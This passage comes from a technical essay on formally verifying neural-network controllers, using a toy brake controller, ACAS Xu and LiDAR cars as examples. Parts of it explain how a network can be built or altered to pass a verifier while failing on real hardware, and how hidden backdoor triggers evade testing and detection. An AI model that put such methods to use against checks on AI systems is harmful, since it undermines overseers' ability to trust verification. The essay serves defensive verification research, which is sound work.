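|---|---|---|---|---|
| As listed | 100,000,000 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Large numbers first | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the next layer multiplies this output by 8 to get the braking command, one order gives full braking and the other gives none.

The weight file doesn't fix the order of arithmetic operations, which the compiler, the maths library and the chip all influence. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check network computations without trusting the hardware, notes that results also vary with how software merges and schedules operations. Some systems force every run to give identical results, but this makes them considerably slower and takes considerable engineering work.

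Trained networks rarely contain numbers as unbalanced as these, and a braking command of 2.9999998 instead of 3 makes no physical difference. Rounding matters more when a controller chooses between options with nearly equal scores, as the ACAS Xu networks often do.

### Certified networks that break the property

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier that relies on a commercial optimisation solver. They took 64 images that MIPVerify had barely certified as robust, meaning that no small change to the image would alter its label, and tested five ways in which the PyTorch library can compute the same network. In 82 of the 320 combinations, they found a permitted change that altered the label when the network ran. Each implementation failed on at least eight images, and the worst, a fast method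 with larger rounding errors, failed on 32.

CROWN, the straight-line method, gave no false certifications for the borderline images because its limits were too loose to certify any of them. It did give false certifications when Jia and Rinard also designed the network. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) also built networks for which rounding errors make a complete verifier give wrong results.

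An attacker can build a network that behaves as verified at full precision but differently on a particular device, so careful arithmetic inside the verifier does not solve the problem. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) demonstrated a related weakness in a formally verified certifier that calculates in exact fractions. He tested the certifier on three image classifiers, first with their ordinary weights and then with weights altered to magnify rounding errors by a factor of about a million.

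With the ordinary weights, Murray found false certificates only for image changes of about two millionths or less, and none at the standard limits of 0.141 to 0.3. With the altered weights, his search refuted 0.25, 2.5 and 7.9 percent of the certificates for the three networks at the standard limits. The true shares may be higher, since the search can miss cases. The alterations lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points and did not change the certifier's calculation of the networks' sensitivity. An engineer who trained the network herself therefore has less to worry about than one who received the weights from an untrusted supplier.

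### Allowing for the rounding error

A sound analysis has to account for rounding both in the verifier's own calculations and on the device. The verifier can account for its own rounding by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness in the tool description that Kaulen and colleagues reproduce. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) adds that the tool can't change the rounding direction on a graphics processor, so it loses its soundness with respect to real arithmetic there. In the 2025 competition PyRAT ran on ordinary processors, while alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT used machines with graphics processors.

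Outward rounding keeps the verifier's limits valid for the network in exact arithmetic, but it doesn't cover the additional rounding on the device. In VNN-COMP, the organisers check a reported violation by running the network in ordinary software, whereas a proof concerns the network in exact arithmetic.

Proving a slightly stronger property than necessary can allow for the device's rounding error, but Jia and Rinard point out that an arbitrary margin guarantees nothing, so one must first bound the error. If the device's command never differs from the exact command by more than D, then proving u ≥ 3 + D for the exact network also proves u ≥ 3 for the device. The sound brake controller does not satisfy the stronger property for any positive D, because its lowest command under the braking rule is exactly 3.

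Murray calculates such a bound for robustness. The original certifier compares the highest score with each of the others. It accepts an image if the lead m is greater than Lε, where ε is the largest permitted change to the image and L is a Lipschitz constant for the lead. In outline, his version requires

m > Lε + D,

where D bounds the effect of rounding across the whole permitted range. Suppose m is 0.25, L is 2 and ε is 0.1. With D = 0.00001 the image passes easily. If altered weights make D a million times larger, the right-hand side becomes 10.2 and the certifier rejects the image.

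Murray's certifier rejected every certificate that he had refuted, and took milliseconds per image. It lost few certificates by accounting for rounding, except on one classifier, and extra measurements before deployment recovered most of the lost ones. ERAN is, to Murray's knowledge, the only other public verifier that accounts for rounding in networks of this size. It lost most of its certificates on three of the five image classifiers compared, even under a lenient version of its rounding calculation. Both tools certified against small changes to individual images. Certifying a braking rule over a wide range of speeds and gaps would require a bound on the rounding error across that whole range.

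### Verifying the C code directly

Another approach is to translate the network into C and give the code to a software verifier that models each floating-point operation exactly. The C program specifies the order of the additions, and the proof applies to the device if the compiler preserves that order.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives an example of an error that exact modelling can find. SoftSign, an alternative to the ReLU, computes x/(|x| + 1), which always rises with x. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. A proof over the real numbers that the output never falls as x rises would be correct, but the property fails on the device.

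The paper introduces NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 C programs with known answers. The programs range from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters, and about half contain a violation. The time and memory limits were the same as in SV-COMP.

| Verifier | Correct | Wrong proofs | False alarms | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 0 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
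| Pinaka | 115 | 0 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 0 | 853 |
| CPAchecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 0 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

CPAchecker and UAutomizer do well on ordinary C programs in SV-COMP, but solved only about 4 percent of the neural-network test programs. CBMC solved the most, but about a quarter of its verdicts were wrong. Many of its false alarms involved functions such as the exponential, whose code was missing from the test programs. Supplying that code removed nearly all the wrong verdicts on the affected programs, although CBMC then reached far fewer verdicts.

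The tools did best on single layers of 2 to 10 values, where the average verifier solved 42 percent of the tasks. The benchmark also includes 296 tasks on three reinforcement-learning controllers, for balancing a pole, joining an aircraft formation and docking a spacecraft. Each controller has two layers of 64 to 256 units, roughly the size of an ACAS Xu network. CBMC solved 80 of these tasks, and no other tool solved any. The expected answers came from VNN-COMP verifiers, which ignore rounding.

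Those answers appear to carry over to the C code in most cases. The benchmark's creators took 208 properties that VNN-COMP tools had shown to be false and ran the counterexamples on the translated networks. They reproduced a violation for all but two. This check did not cover properties that the tools had proved true.

### Quantised networks

Small devices often use quantised networks, which store numbers in a coarse format such as 8-bit integers. Integer addition gives the same result in any order, as long as no sum exceeds the largest number the format can hold. A verifier can then analyse the exact arithmetic the chip performs.

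Jia and Rinard suggest a way to get the same benefit from floating-point hardware. Suppose all weights and intermediate values are multiples of 0.1. Every product is then a multiple of 0.01, and so is every sum of products. If the accumulated error is always below 0.005, rounding to the nearest hundredth recovers the exact answer, whatever order the chip added the products in.

The proof has to come after quantisation, because rounding the network's numbers can change the controller's behaviour. If b is 40.6 in the brake controller, a hot cabin weakens braking by 2.4 units. Rounding the biases to whole numbers changes b to 41, and heat then removes all 4 units of braking. If b were 40.4, the same rounding would change it to 40 and remove the fault.

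In theory, finite precision need not make verification harder. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) shows that verifying a finite-precision network against linear specifications, such as the braking rule, is in NP. Verification over the real numbers is also in NP, so a higher complexity class doesn't explain why software verifiers do poorly on such rules.

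The problem becomes harder if the specification can refer to individual bits of the inputs and outputs. For some quantised networks it is then PSPACE-complete, a result that Wurm credits to Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and researchers believe its hardest problems are harder than any in NP. Verification might be even harder with general floating-point numbers, whose exponents have no fixed limit.

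### When the weights change in memory

A proof also assumes that the device uses the weights the verifier analysed, but radiation or a deliberate attack can change a weight by flipping a bit in memory. In the sound brake controller, if a fault flips the sign bit of h4's weight, the weight changes from 4 to −4, and h4 adds to the effect of h3 instead of cancelling it. At 40.5 degrees, the command is then 0 instead of 4.

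An engineer can check a short list of such faults one at a time. The brake controller has 21 numbers of 32 bits each, so 672 single-bit faults are possible. Each fault produces a network with known weights, which an ordinary verifier can analyse. An ACAS Xu network has about 416,000 possible single-bit faults and about 87 billion pairs of them.

Some chips store weights as analogue quantities, which are never exact, so the engineer would like the proof to cover every combination of weights within a tolerance. If the weights of h3 and h4 can each be wrong by 0.1, the two units may no longer cancel exactly. At 50 degrees, where both output 10, the braking command can fall from 4 to 2 and break the rule.

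Wurm proves that verification with uncertain weights is complete for the *existential theory of the reals*, the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. That problem is at least as hard as any problem in NP and probably harder. The result holds even if each weight varies only within a very small range, and even for networks without ReLUs, which are easy to verify when the weights are known.

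Verification is harder when the weights are unknown as well as the input, because the unknowns are multiplied together. If a weight is known to be 4 and the input x is unknown, their product is 4x, which is linear, but an unknown weight w gives wx, which is not. Further layers multiply in more unknowns. Ordinary verifiers can analyse a ReLU network by splitting it into linear cases, fixing each ReLU as active or inactive, but with unknown weights the formulas remain nonlinear even after every ReLU is fixed.

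An exact verifier built for fixed weights will probably need more than minor changes to handle uncertain ones. A tool can still over-approximate by giving each weight a range and calculating limits on the command, as interval analysis does for inputs, but the limits may be too loose to prove anything. Memory that detects or corrects flipped bits avoids part of the problem by keeping the weights as they were in the proof.

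### Errors in the verifier

Verifiers are large programs and have bugs of their own. NeuroCodeBench 2.0 reports up to 295 wrong verdicts from the 2022 and 2023 versions of ESBMC. The cause was a mistake in one of ESBMC's proof algorithms, which remained undiscovered until the release of the first version of the benchmark. The 2024 version made no errors, the 2025 version solved 231 tasks but got 10 wrong, and the 2026 version again made no errors but solved only 114.

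Benchmarks with known answers can expose such bugs, but can't show that a particular proof is right. A proof certificate can, because it plays the same part as a witness in SV-COMP. For a ReLU network, the certificate can list the cases into which the verifier split the problem and give a contradiction for each. For example, the proof of the braking rule for temperatures up to 40 degrees split on h2, so its certificate would rule out a violation (u < 3) in two cases:

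1. If h2 is on, the command is 4, which contradicts u < 3.
2. If h2 is off, the command is v − d + 2. Adding v ≥ 6 and −d ≥ −5 gives v − d ≥ 1, so u is at least 3, which is again a contradiction.

In each case, the certificate only needs to list which inequalities to add and the multiplier for each. Farkas's lemma (1902) guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. The checker doesn't have to search for anything, and it can use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors of its own.

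The main drawback of certificates is their size. A certificate for Reluplex's longest ACAS Xu search, which had about 1.5 million splits, would need a contradiction for roughly as many cases. If each contradiction used 300 inequalities, the certificate would contain around 450 million multipliers. The verifier would also have to record them all as it ran. If the verifier finds a violation, the input that causes it is the only certificate needed.

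Proving the verifier itself correct would avoid the need for a certificate with every result. Such a proof is easier for a small certifier like the one Murray tested than for a tool with many interacting techniques. Murray checked the theory behind his certifier in Rocq, a theorem prover, but he ran his experiments with a separate Python implementation that has no such proof. A bug in that implementation could still produce a false certificate.

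## Which dangerous behaviours can a valid proof leave out?

A verifier can prove that the faulty brake controller, the version with b = 41, obeys the braking rule at every temperature up to 40 degrees. The proof is correct, but at 41 degrees the brakes stay off. The engineer excluded this failure from the specification by setting the upper limit at 40 degrees, so a better verifier would not find it either. A proof can also miss a danger if it relies on a wrong description of the sensors or the car, if the controller later changes, or if nobody included the harm in the specification.

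### Inputs outside the specification

Many specifications start from an example input and require the output to stay the same for nearby inputs. Suppose an engineer tests the faulty controller at 10, 20 and 30 degrees and proves that a change of up to 5 degrees from each never affects the brakes. All three proofs succeed, but they cover no temperature above 35 degrees, so they would miss a fault that occurs only above that point.

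A trigger may be far from every tested input. Training corrects the network's answers on the training data but largely leaves its behaviour on other inputs to chance. Someone who plants a trigger can choose a condition that testers are unlikely to create, much as Volkswagen's firmware fully controlled emissions only under test conditions.

*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows how little neighbourhoods around reference points can cover. It considers the situations in a head-on encounter where an ACAS Xu network should advise a weak left turn. Boxes around three reference points, each limited by the nearest input with a different advisory, covered about 4 percent of these situations. The paper also studies an alternative, which fixes some of the network's ReLUs as on or off. A verifier then proves that every input with this activation pattern gets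 the same advisory.

| Specification | Share of the weak-left region covered |
|---|---|
| Boxes around three reference points | 4.23% |
| A separate activation pattern for each point | 7.64% |
| One pattern that the three points share | 10.61% |
| One pattern learned from the whole region | 26.36% |
| The same pattern without its unnecessary ReLUs | 32.43% |

Even the last specification leaves out two-thirds of the region. Geng and colleagues describe the underlying problem as circular, because verification requires a precise definition of the right answer and engineers use machine learning where they can't write one down.

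A verifier that checks every possible input may report violations on inputs that never occur. *VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) trains a second network to model how likely each input is, then restricts the proof to the most likely ones. For a classifier of handwritten digits, an ordinary verifier returned meaningless noise as counterexamples, while the restricted search returned images that resembled digits. The restriction is risky if the proof is meant to rule out triggers, because it can leave out rare inputs. If the cabin exceeds 41 degrees in only one reading out of a thousand, the most typical 99 percent of readings may include none above 41 degrees.

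### Searching for a trigger

An engineer can also search for triggers directly. For the brake controller, she could check whether some temperature keeps the brakes off for every gap and closing speed. If the thermometer reports only 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 degrees, she needs six checks, and the one at 50 degrees finds the fault. If the trigger could be any combination of 30 on/off signals, she would have about a billion combinations to check.

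Wurm shows that a general shortcut is unlikely. In his version of the problem, each chosen input takes a value from a finite list, and the task is to decide whether some setting of those inputs forces the network to give a particular answer whatever the other inputs are. An ordinary robustness check can determine this for one setting. Searching over settings puts a "there exists" before the "for all", which moves the problem to the second level of the *polynomial hierarchy*, a series of problem classes in which each level adds one more switch between "there exists" and "for all". Wurm proves that the problem is complete for that level. If a number of robustness checks that grows only moderately with the size of the network were always enough, the hierarchy would collapse, which most theorists consider very unlikely.

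This is a worst-case result, so finding the trigger in a particular network may still be easy. It also covers only triggers that work on every input. Wurm leaves open whether the problem is equally hard for triggers that can take any real value.

He shows that treating on/off values as continuous can mislead a search. In his example, a value of 0.5 counts as neither on nor off and forces the answer, though no real signal could have that value. He suggests this may be why some detection tools report triggers that nobody planted, but he has not tested the explanation.

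Deliberately hidden triggers can be even harder to find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant some behaviours that no efficient method can detect.

Some planted triggers can still be detected. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a network only through the labels of its training examples. If training on those examples teaches the network to recognise the trigger, a defender can use the same procedure to train another network to recognise it. An attacker can't plant a trigger this way if its condition is too hard to learn. However, the defender needs about as many labelled examples as the attacker used, including inputs that contain the trigger, and an engineer with a suspect controller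 may have none. The experiments used four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so they don't show how often this defence would work on controllers.

The cryptographic result also doesn't prevent a proof about a particular small controller. If a sound verifier proves that the controller obeys the braking rule over the full range of every sensor, no trigger in that range can make it break the rule, no matter who trained the network. The verifier doesn't have to identify the trigger. But a trigger could still cause a harm that the rule doesn't cover, such as full braking on an empty road.

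### No formula says which images show a pedestrian

A verifier can't directly check the rule "brake if a pedestrian is within ten metres" for a controller that receives camera images, because nobody can write down which combinations of pixel values show a pedestrian. Researchers have tried to address this by modelling the sensor, so that the specification can refer to positions and distances instead.

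The easiest sensor to model is LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams, because geometry predicts its readings. If a wall is 3 metres ahead and a beam leaves the scanner at 60 degrees to the straight-ahead direction, the beam travels 3/cos 60° = 6 metres. Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2019), in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, use this to analyse a robot moving among obstacles:

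1. Their program divides the floor plan into regions in which each beam always hits the same wall, so that the processed readings are a linear function of the robot's position.
2. For each region, a solver lists the activation patterns that the network can have there.
3. It works out which regions the robot can move to next, and from these steps which starting positions are safe.

With 298 beams and 12 obstacle corners, the first step produced 142,487 regions in 87 seconds. Analysing the network was harder. In one region, a network with 32 neurons had 11 feasible patterns out of 4.3 billion conceivable ones, and finding them took 3 seconds. For a network with 62 neurons in three hidden layers, finding the 45 feasible patterns in a single region took three and a half hours. The method also assumes that the obstacles are polygons in known positions, that the robot's motion is linear, and that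 every beam returns the correct distance.

### A verified car that crashed

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, tested what happens when that last assumption fails. They trained controllers for a small racing car that drives along corridors using LiDAR, then tried to prove that the car never comes within 0.3 metres of a wall. The proof covered 7 seconds of driving, including one right-angled turn, from starting positions within a range 20 centimetres wide.

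The tool handled only a small fraction of the 1,081 beams in a full scan. It verified several networks that used 21 beams and almost completed the proof for one that used 41, but failed with 61. Analysing the network took only about a tenth of the time. Analysing the geometry of the corridor took most of the rest, because a beam could hit any of several walls when the position was uncertain.

Ivanov and colleagues then ran twelve of the 21-beam controllers on the real car, in a corridor with the same dimensions as the model. They made ten runs per controller with most reflective surfaces covered, and ten with the corridor as it was. Adding up their results gives:

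| Controllers | Safe runs, reflections mostly covered | Safe runs, corridor unmodified |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with a completed proof | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| Five without one | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

One controller's safety proof was valid for a geometric model that left out the false readings caused by reflective surfaces. When such a surface deflects a beam, the scanner reports that nothing is there, so the network's input shows an opening where there is a wall. The controller was safe in nine runs out of ten when these surfaces were covered and in none when they were uncovered.

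Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe driving when the real corridor resembles the model. But the unverified controllers did equally well in the covered corridor, so the totals don't show that verified controllers were safer there. The training algorithm made more difference. In the unmodified corridor, controllers trained with one algorithm were safe in 54 of 60 runs, compared with 22 of 60 for the other. A missing proof is also weak evidence of danger, because the verification tool may have run out of time.

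The researchers reproduced the failures in simulation by deleting five beams near the turn. That gave them a better sensor model, but they could not train a controller that was robust to the missing beams.

### Replacing the camera with an image generator

Cameras have no comparable formula, so researchers have trained networks to generate the images. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, applied this to an aircraft that taxis along a runway using a camera on its wing. (Sydney Katz is a different researcher from the Katz behind Reluplex.) Their procedure was:

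1. They collected 10,000 images from a flight simulator, all from one 200-metre stretch of runway, with the aircraft up to 11 metres from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course.
2. They trained a generator to produce an image from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that stand for other variation, such as whether a dash of the centreline is visible.
3. They attached the generator to the controller, which gave a network with four inputs instead of 128 pixel values.
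4. They used existing closed-loop methods to prove that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves towards its centre.

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists the simplifications behind this result. The controller received 8 × 16 pixel greyscale images instead of the original 200 × 360 colour ones. The proof used a small generator network that imitated a more capable one.

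The guarantee covers only the images that the generator can produce, as with the taxiing model that Vincent and Schwager enumerated. To check how good a substitute the generator was, Katz, Corso and colleagues searched for the generated image closest to each training image. This can reveal that the generator misses something in the training data, but not that the data also lack a condition, such as snow or a different part of the runway.

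The two extra numbers have no defined physical meaning, so it is hard to say which conditions the proof covers. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) replaces them with physical quantities such as lighting, so an engineer can state the range of conditions covered. The paper's generator also reproduced unseen images more faithfully than earlier generators with up to 130 times as many parameters.

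In tests on simulated emergency braking with grey images, a new verification procedure resolved all of the 38 percent of starting states that an earlier verifier had left unresolved. On the colour version, for which nobody had published a result, it resolved more than 80 percent of starting states. A small group of states counts as resolved if the procedure either proves it safe or finds a failure in it, so a resolved state may still be unsafe.

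A violation found with an imperfect image generator can still be useful, because engineers can try to reproduce it on the real system. Akinwande and colleagues cite work in which failures found in learned models carried over to real systems. A proof of safety, however, depends on the generator covering every relevant image.

### Contracts on perception error

Another approach sets a limit on how wrong the perception system's estimates may be, without modelling images, and proves that the rest of the system can tolerate errors of that size. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) replaces the vision network in the proof with a function that returns a set of possible estimates for each true state. To choose the sets, it starts from a controller that is safe when its measurements are perfect, then looks for errors under which the controller stays safe.

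*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) calls such a function a *perception contract* and gives it two conditions. The sets must contain every estimate the real perception system returns, at least in some relevant part of its environment, and the closed loop must remain safe for every estimate in the sets. Researchers have built perception contracts for lane keeping and automated landing.

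Suppose the sound brake controller relies on a camera that can misjudge the gap by half a metre. At a closing speed of 6 and a true gap of 5, the camera may report 5.5. The command is then 6 − 5.5 + 2 = 2.5, which breaks the braking rule. An engineer can find this failure without a formula for images, and can require a better camera or a controller that brakes earlier.

The remaining gap in the argument is the half-metre error bound. Engineers estimate it from test images, and no proof shows that the error will stay below it in fog. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) therefore first derives a safety guarantee from sample runs, then checks whether it still holds using data from the setting where the system will operate. This check can reveal a change in conditions only if someone has collected data under the new conditions.

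### When the road is wet or the brakes are slow

Even with perfect sensors, a closed-loop proof depends on the equations for the plant. The table shows the sound brake controller under two small changes to the plant, starting from the worst state in the earlier reachability example, a gap of 9 metres and a closing speed of 5 metres per second.

| Plant | Result |
|---|---|
| As in the model | stops about 20 centimetres short |
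| Wet road, so the car gets half the commanded deceleration | collision at about 3.2 metres per second |
| Each command takes effect half a second late | collision at about 3.6 metres per second |

The network and the formula for its commands are the same in all three cases. An engineer who expects wet roads can let the braking force in the model vary between half and full strength, as Prebet and colleagues did when they used ranges for braking force and reaction time. The proof would then fail, as it should. She has to treat worn brake pads and a heavier load the same way, which requires her to think of each effect and know how large it can get.

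Simplifications that make a proof possible also limit where it applies. Ivanov and colleagues assumed that their racing car had constant throttle and didn't slip sideways, which is reasonable at the top speed in their study, about 2.4 metres per second. The car can reach 40 miles per hour (about 18 metres per second), but their proof doesn't apply at that speed.

Other people's behaviour is harder to model than friction. The proof for adaptive cruise control assumed that the car ahead brakes with one fixed command. The proof would be more useful if it also covered harder braking, but it could not cover everything other drivers might do, because no controller can avoid a driver who is determined to hit it. Engineers therefore have to assume some limit on other people's behaviour. The controller itself can make that assumption false. If a verified car always leaves a large gap, for example,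 other drivers may start to cut into it.

### Controllers that remember

The proofs described so far mostly treat the command as a function of the current readings. A *recurrent* policy also has a memory, a list of numbers that it updates at every step and uses at the next. If m is the memory, the controller computes

uₜ = π(xₜ, mₜ) and mₜ₊₁ = g(xₜ, mₜ).

A sequence of events can trigger dangerous behaviour even if none of them is unusual by itself. Suppose a programmer gives the working brake controller a memory value m that starts at 0 and increases by 1 at every reading, then subtracts ReLU(m − 1000) from the braking command. With ten readings a second, the brakes work normally for 100 seconds and then fade out within half a second. A proof covering only the first 5 seconds would still succeed, and tests that restart the controller every minute would all pass, however many were run, because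 m never reaches 1000.

Joining one copy of the network for each step would expose the fault, but it would take more than 1,000 copies, or more than 300,000 ReLUs for a network the size of ACAS Xu. Induction is more practical if an engineer can find a set of states and memory values that the system never leaves. In this example the counter grows without limit, so no set with m below 1,000 qualifies and the proof correctly fails. In a trained policy, the memory may be hundreds of numbers with no obvious meaning, which makes a suitable set much harder to guess.

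### Controllers that keep learning

A proof about one set of weights doesn't cover later ones. If a controller continues to learn after the proof, a single update that changes b from 40 to 41 is enough to disable the brakes on a hot day. Verifying each new version before installing it is realistic for a small network updated once a month, but not for one whose weights change during every flight.

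In *Formally Analyzing Adaptive Flight Control*, Tiwari examines an aircraft with an ordinary controller and a neural network that adds a correction. If damage changes how the aircraft responds, the network adjusts its weights in flight to compensate. Neither the damage nor the weights are known in advance, so Tiwari looks for a Lyapunov function that works for all their possible values.

He proved that the tracking error, the difference between the desired and actual rates of roll, pitch and yaw, eventually falls below a fixed fraction of the error in the network's correction. The fraction can be any value above one-fifth. For example, if the correction is wrong by at most 5 units, the tracking error eventually falls below 1.01 units.

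The result holds for any weights, but it assumes that the correction is reasonably accurate, which is what the learning is meant to achieve. A separate proof that the weights stay bounded assumes that some ideal set of weights would cancel the damage exactly. Tiwari sums up this dependence on assumptions as "You verify what you model."

His simulations also show a problem that the proved properties don't cover. Learning made the damaged aircraft follow commands much more closely, but it introduced rapid oscillations, especially in yaw. A bound on the tracking error allows small oscillations, even ones that passengers or the airframe might not tolerate.

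### Harms that nobody specified

The braking rule sets a minimum braking command when the car ahead is close. A controller that always applies full braking satisfies this rule, but could cause a rear-end collision by braking on a motorway when the road ahead is clear. An engineer who notices this can add a rule against unnecessary braking. But a rule can refer only to quantities in the model, and the brake model has no variable for the car behind.

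For a narrow controller, engineers can draw on decades of accidents to write the list of rules. People disagree much more about whether anyone could write an adequate list for a highly capable AI system. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed quantitative safety guarantees for such systems, with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The cruise-control proof has the same structure, with six equations as its world model and a minimum distance as its specification.

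Critics doubt that the structure can be scaled up. A capable system that acts in the physical world may affect people, markets and ecosystems, and nobody has equations for these as reliable as those for a car. Even with the racing car, where the researchers knew the dimensions of the corridor, a few shiny surfaces made a verified controller crash. Defining harm raises the same circular problem that Geng and colleagues describe for machine learning in general, and a mistake in the definition matters more if the system is good at finding plans that satisfy the wording of a specification but defeat its purpose.

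The proposal partly answers the first objection. Its guarantee is explicitly relative to the world model, which doesn't have to predict everything exactly. The model can give ranges or probabilities, as engineers do when they design a bridge for the worst expected wind, and a range is sufficient if it contains the real outcome. It is hard to know whether the range is wide enough, though, when the system may do things that no one has observed before. A very wide range avoids that risk, but then the verifier may be unable to prove anything, as with the driver who may do anything at all.

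Both objections are weaker when the task is narrow. A system that may only choose settings for a chemical plant needs a model of the plant, not of society, and the plant's operators can list most of the ways it can hurt people. Akinwande and colleagues show that learned world models can support proofs in such limited settings, and that verification with these models is improving. However, their best result with colour images still leaves up to a fifth of the states unresolved, in a simulated braking task with one camera and one controller. That is far from a guarantee for a system that can act almost anywhere, and the main disagreement is over whether more work could close the gap or whether it is impossible to close in principle.

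## Does it help to extract a readable program or add a checked safeguard?

Most of the difficulties described so far come from analysing a network directly. Engineers can avoid some of them by extracting a program that older tools can handle, but a proof about the extracted program often doesn't carry over to the network. They can also leave the network as it is and add a safeguard, a small piece of written code between the network and the actuators. The safeguard's guarantee holds whatever the network does, but it covers only the rule the safeguard enforces.

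### Exact translation

Symbolic execution can turn a ReLU network into a decision tree with the same output for every input. In *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations*, Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues (2023) make such trees more compact by deleting any test whose result follows from earlier tests and merging branches that compute the same function.

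For the sound brake controller (b = 40), these two steps can remove temperature altogether. The branches above and below 40 degrees give the same commands, so merging them removes the test on t and leaves the three-case routine that a programmer would write by hand. With b = 41, the tests at 40 and 41 degrees remain, and an engineer can see what they do to the brakes. Larger networks may not simplify as fully, because the search for matching branches is heuristic and can miss some.

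Engineers can also subtract one structure from another. Subtracting the sound controller from the faulty one leaves three cases:

- up to 40 degrees, the difference is 0;
- between 40 and 41 degrees, it is −4(t − 40);
- from 41 degrees upwards, it is −4.

The gap and the closing speed cancel out, so the result isolates the fault without a hand-written braking rule. Schlüter and colleagues compared two small networks they had trained on the same task, a continuous version of the logical "exclusive or". The outputs differed by more than 0.3 in only eight regions, all near the middle of the input range and far from the four corners, where the task fixes the answer.

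The drawback is that the structure can be exponentially larger than the network. Comparing two structures can take time proportional to the product of their region counts, and an ACAS Xu network probably has about 20 billion regions.

In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) translated neural-network controllers exactly into decision trees. Their controllers choose from a short list of actions. They used the tree for the proof and the network for control, which is valid because the two always choose the same action. They also proved that the tree's size grows only polynomially with the width of the widest layer, but the exponent is roughly the number of inputs times the number of layers. For a network shaped like ACAS Xu, their upper bound is about 10⁴⁰ nodes, ignoring constant factors.

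Their test networks were much smaller, and each translation took less than a minute. In one task, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to reach the top of a hill. The controller had a single hidden unit, and its tree had three leaves. Within 60,000 seconds, the solver could check up to 38 steps using the network and 64 using the tree. A coarser step-by-step analysis ran up to 21 times as fast with trees on this task, and up to twice as fast on CartPole. Chang and colleagues used their own solver for both versions, so the results don't show that checking a tree would be faster than checking the network with a specialised verifier such as alpha-beta-CROWN.

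### VIPER: a tree that imitates the network

A smaller tree is possible if it only has to imitate the network approximately. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which treats the network as a teacher:

1. In the first round the network controls the plant, and in each later round the latest tree does. The program records the states that occur and the action that the network would choose in each.
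2. It adds these examples to the ones from earlier rounds.
3. It draws a training set from the whole collection, choosing states more often if a mistake there would be costly.
4. It fits a new tree, in which each test compares one input with a threshold, such as d ≤ 5.

After the last round, the program keeps the tree that performed best. Letting the tree take control matters because its mistakes lead to states the network would never have entered, and the tree has to learn to recover from them.

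The weight in the third step is the difference in future reward between the network's own choice and the worst available action. Suppose the worst action lowers future reward by 100 points when the car ahead is close and by 2 points on an empty road. A close-range example is then 50 times as likely to enter the training set as an empty-road one. Bastani and colleagues show that counting agreements isn't enough by constructing a task where one policy copies the teacher in every state except one and gets no reward, while another disagrees almost everywhere and gets nearly the full reward.

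With the weighting, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes to play the video game Pong perfectly, whereas an earlier method without the weighting needed 7,967. But the tree's input was seven numbers, such as the ball's position and speed, which other software had to extract from the screen image.

Bastani and colleagues then proved properties of several trees. For a simplified Pong, they used the solver Z3 to check whether a 31-node tree could ever lose. Z3 found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillates and can miss the ball. They added one test at the top of the tree, a simpler fix than most repairs to a network, and Z3 proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses. The result for CartPole was weaker because the proof covered only the first ten time steps and used a linear approximation of the motion.

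### Tree size and lost performance

Harder tasks need larger trees. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) extracted trees with at most 1,024 leaves (the end points that hold the actions) from ten trained networks. The table combines some of their results with those for VIPER. Each task has its own scoring system, so rewards can be compared only within a row.

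| Task | Tree | Tree's reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, VIPER | 769 nodes | 21 | 21 |
| Running robot (half-cheetah), VIPER | 9,757 nodes | 4,014 | 4,189 |
| Running robot (half-cheetah), Ringer and Tokic | at most 1,024 leaves | 5,023 | 8,898 |
| Walking robot | at most 1,024 leaves | 1,815 | 3,917 |
| CartPole | at most 1,024 leaves | 488 | 500 |
| Lunar lander | at most 1,024 leaves | 233 | 149 |

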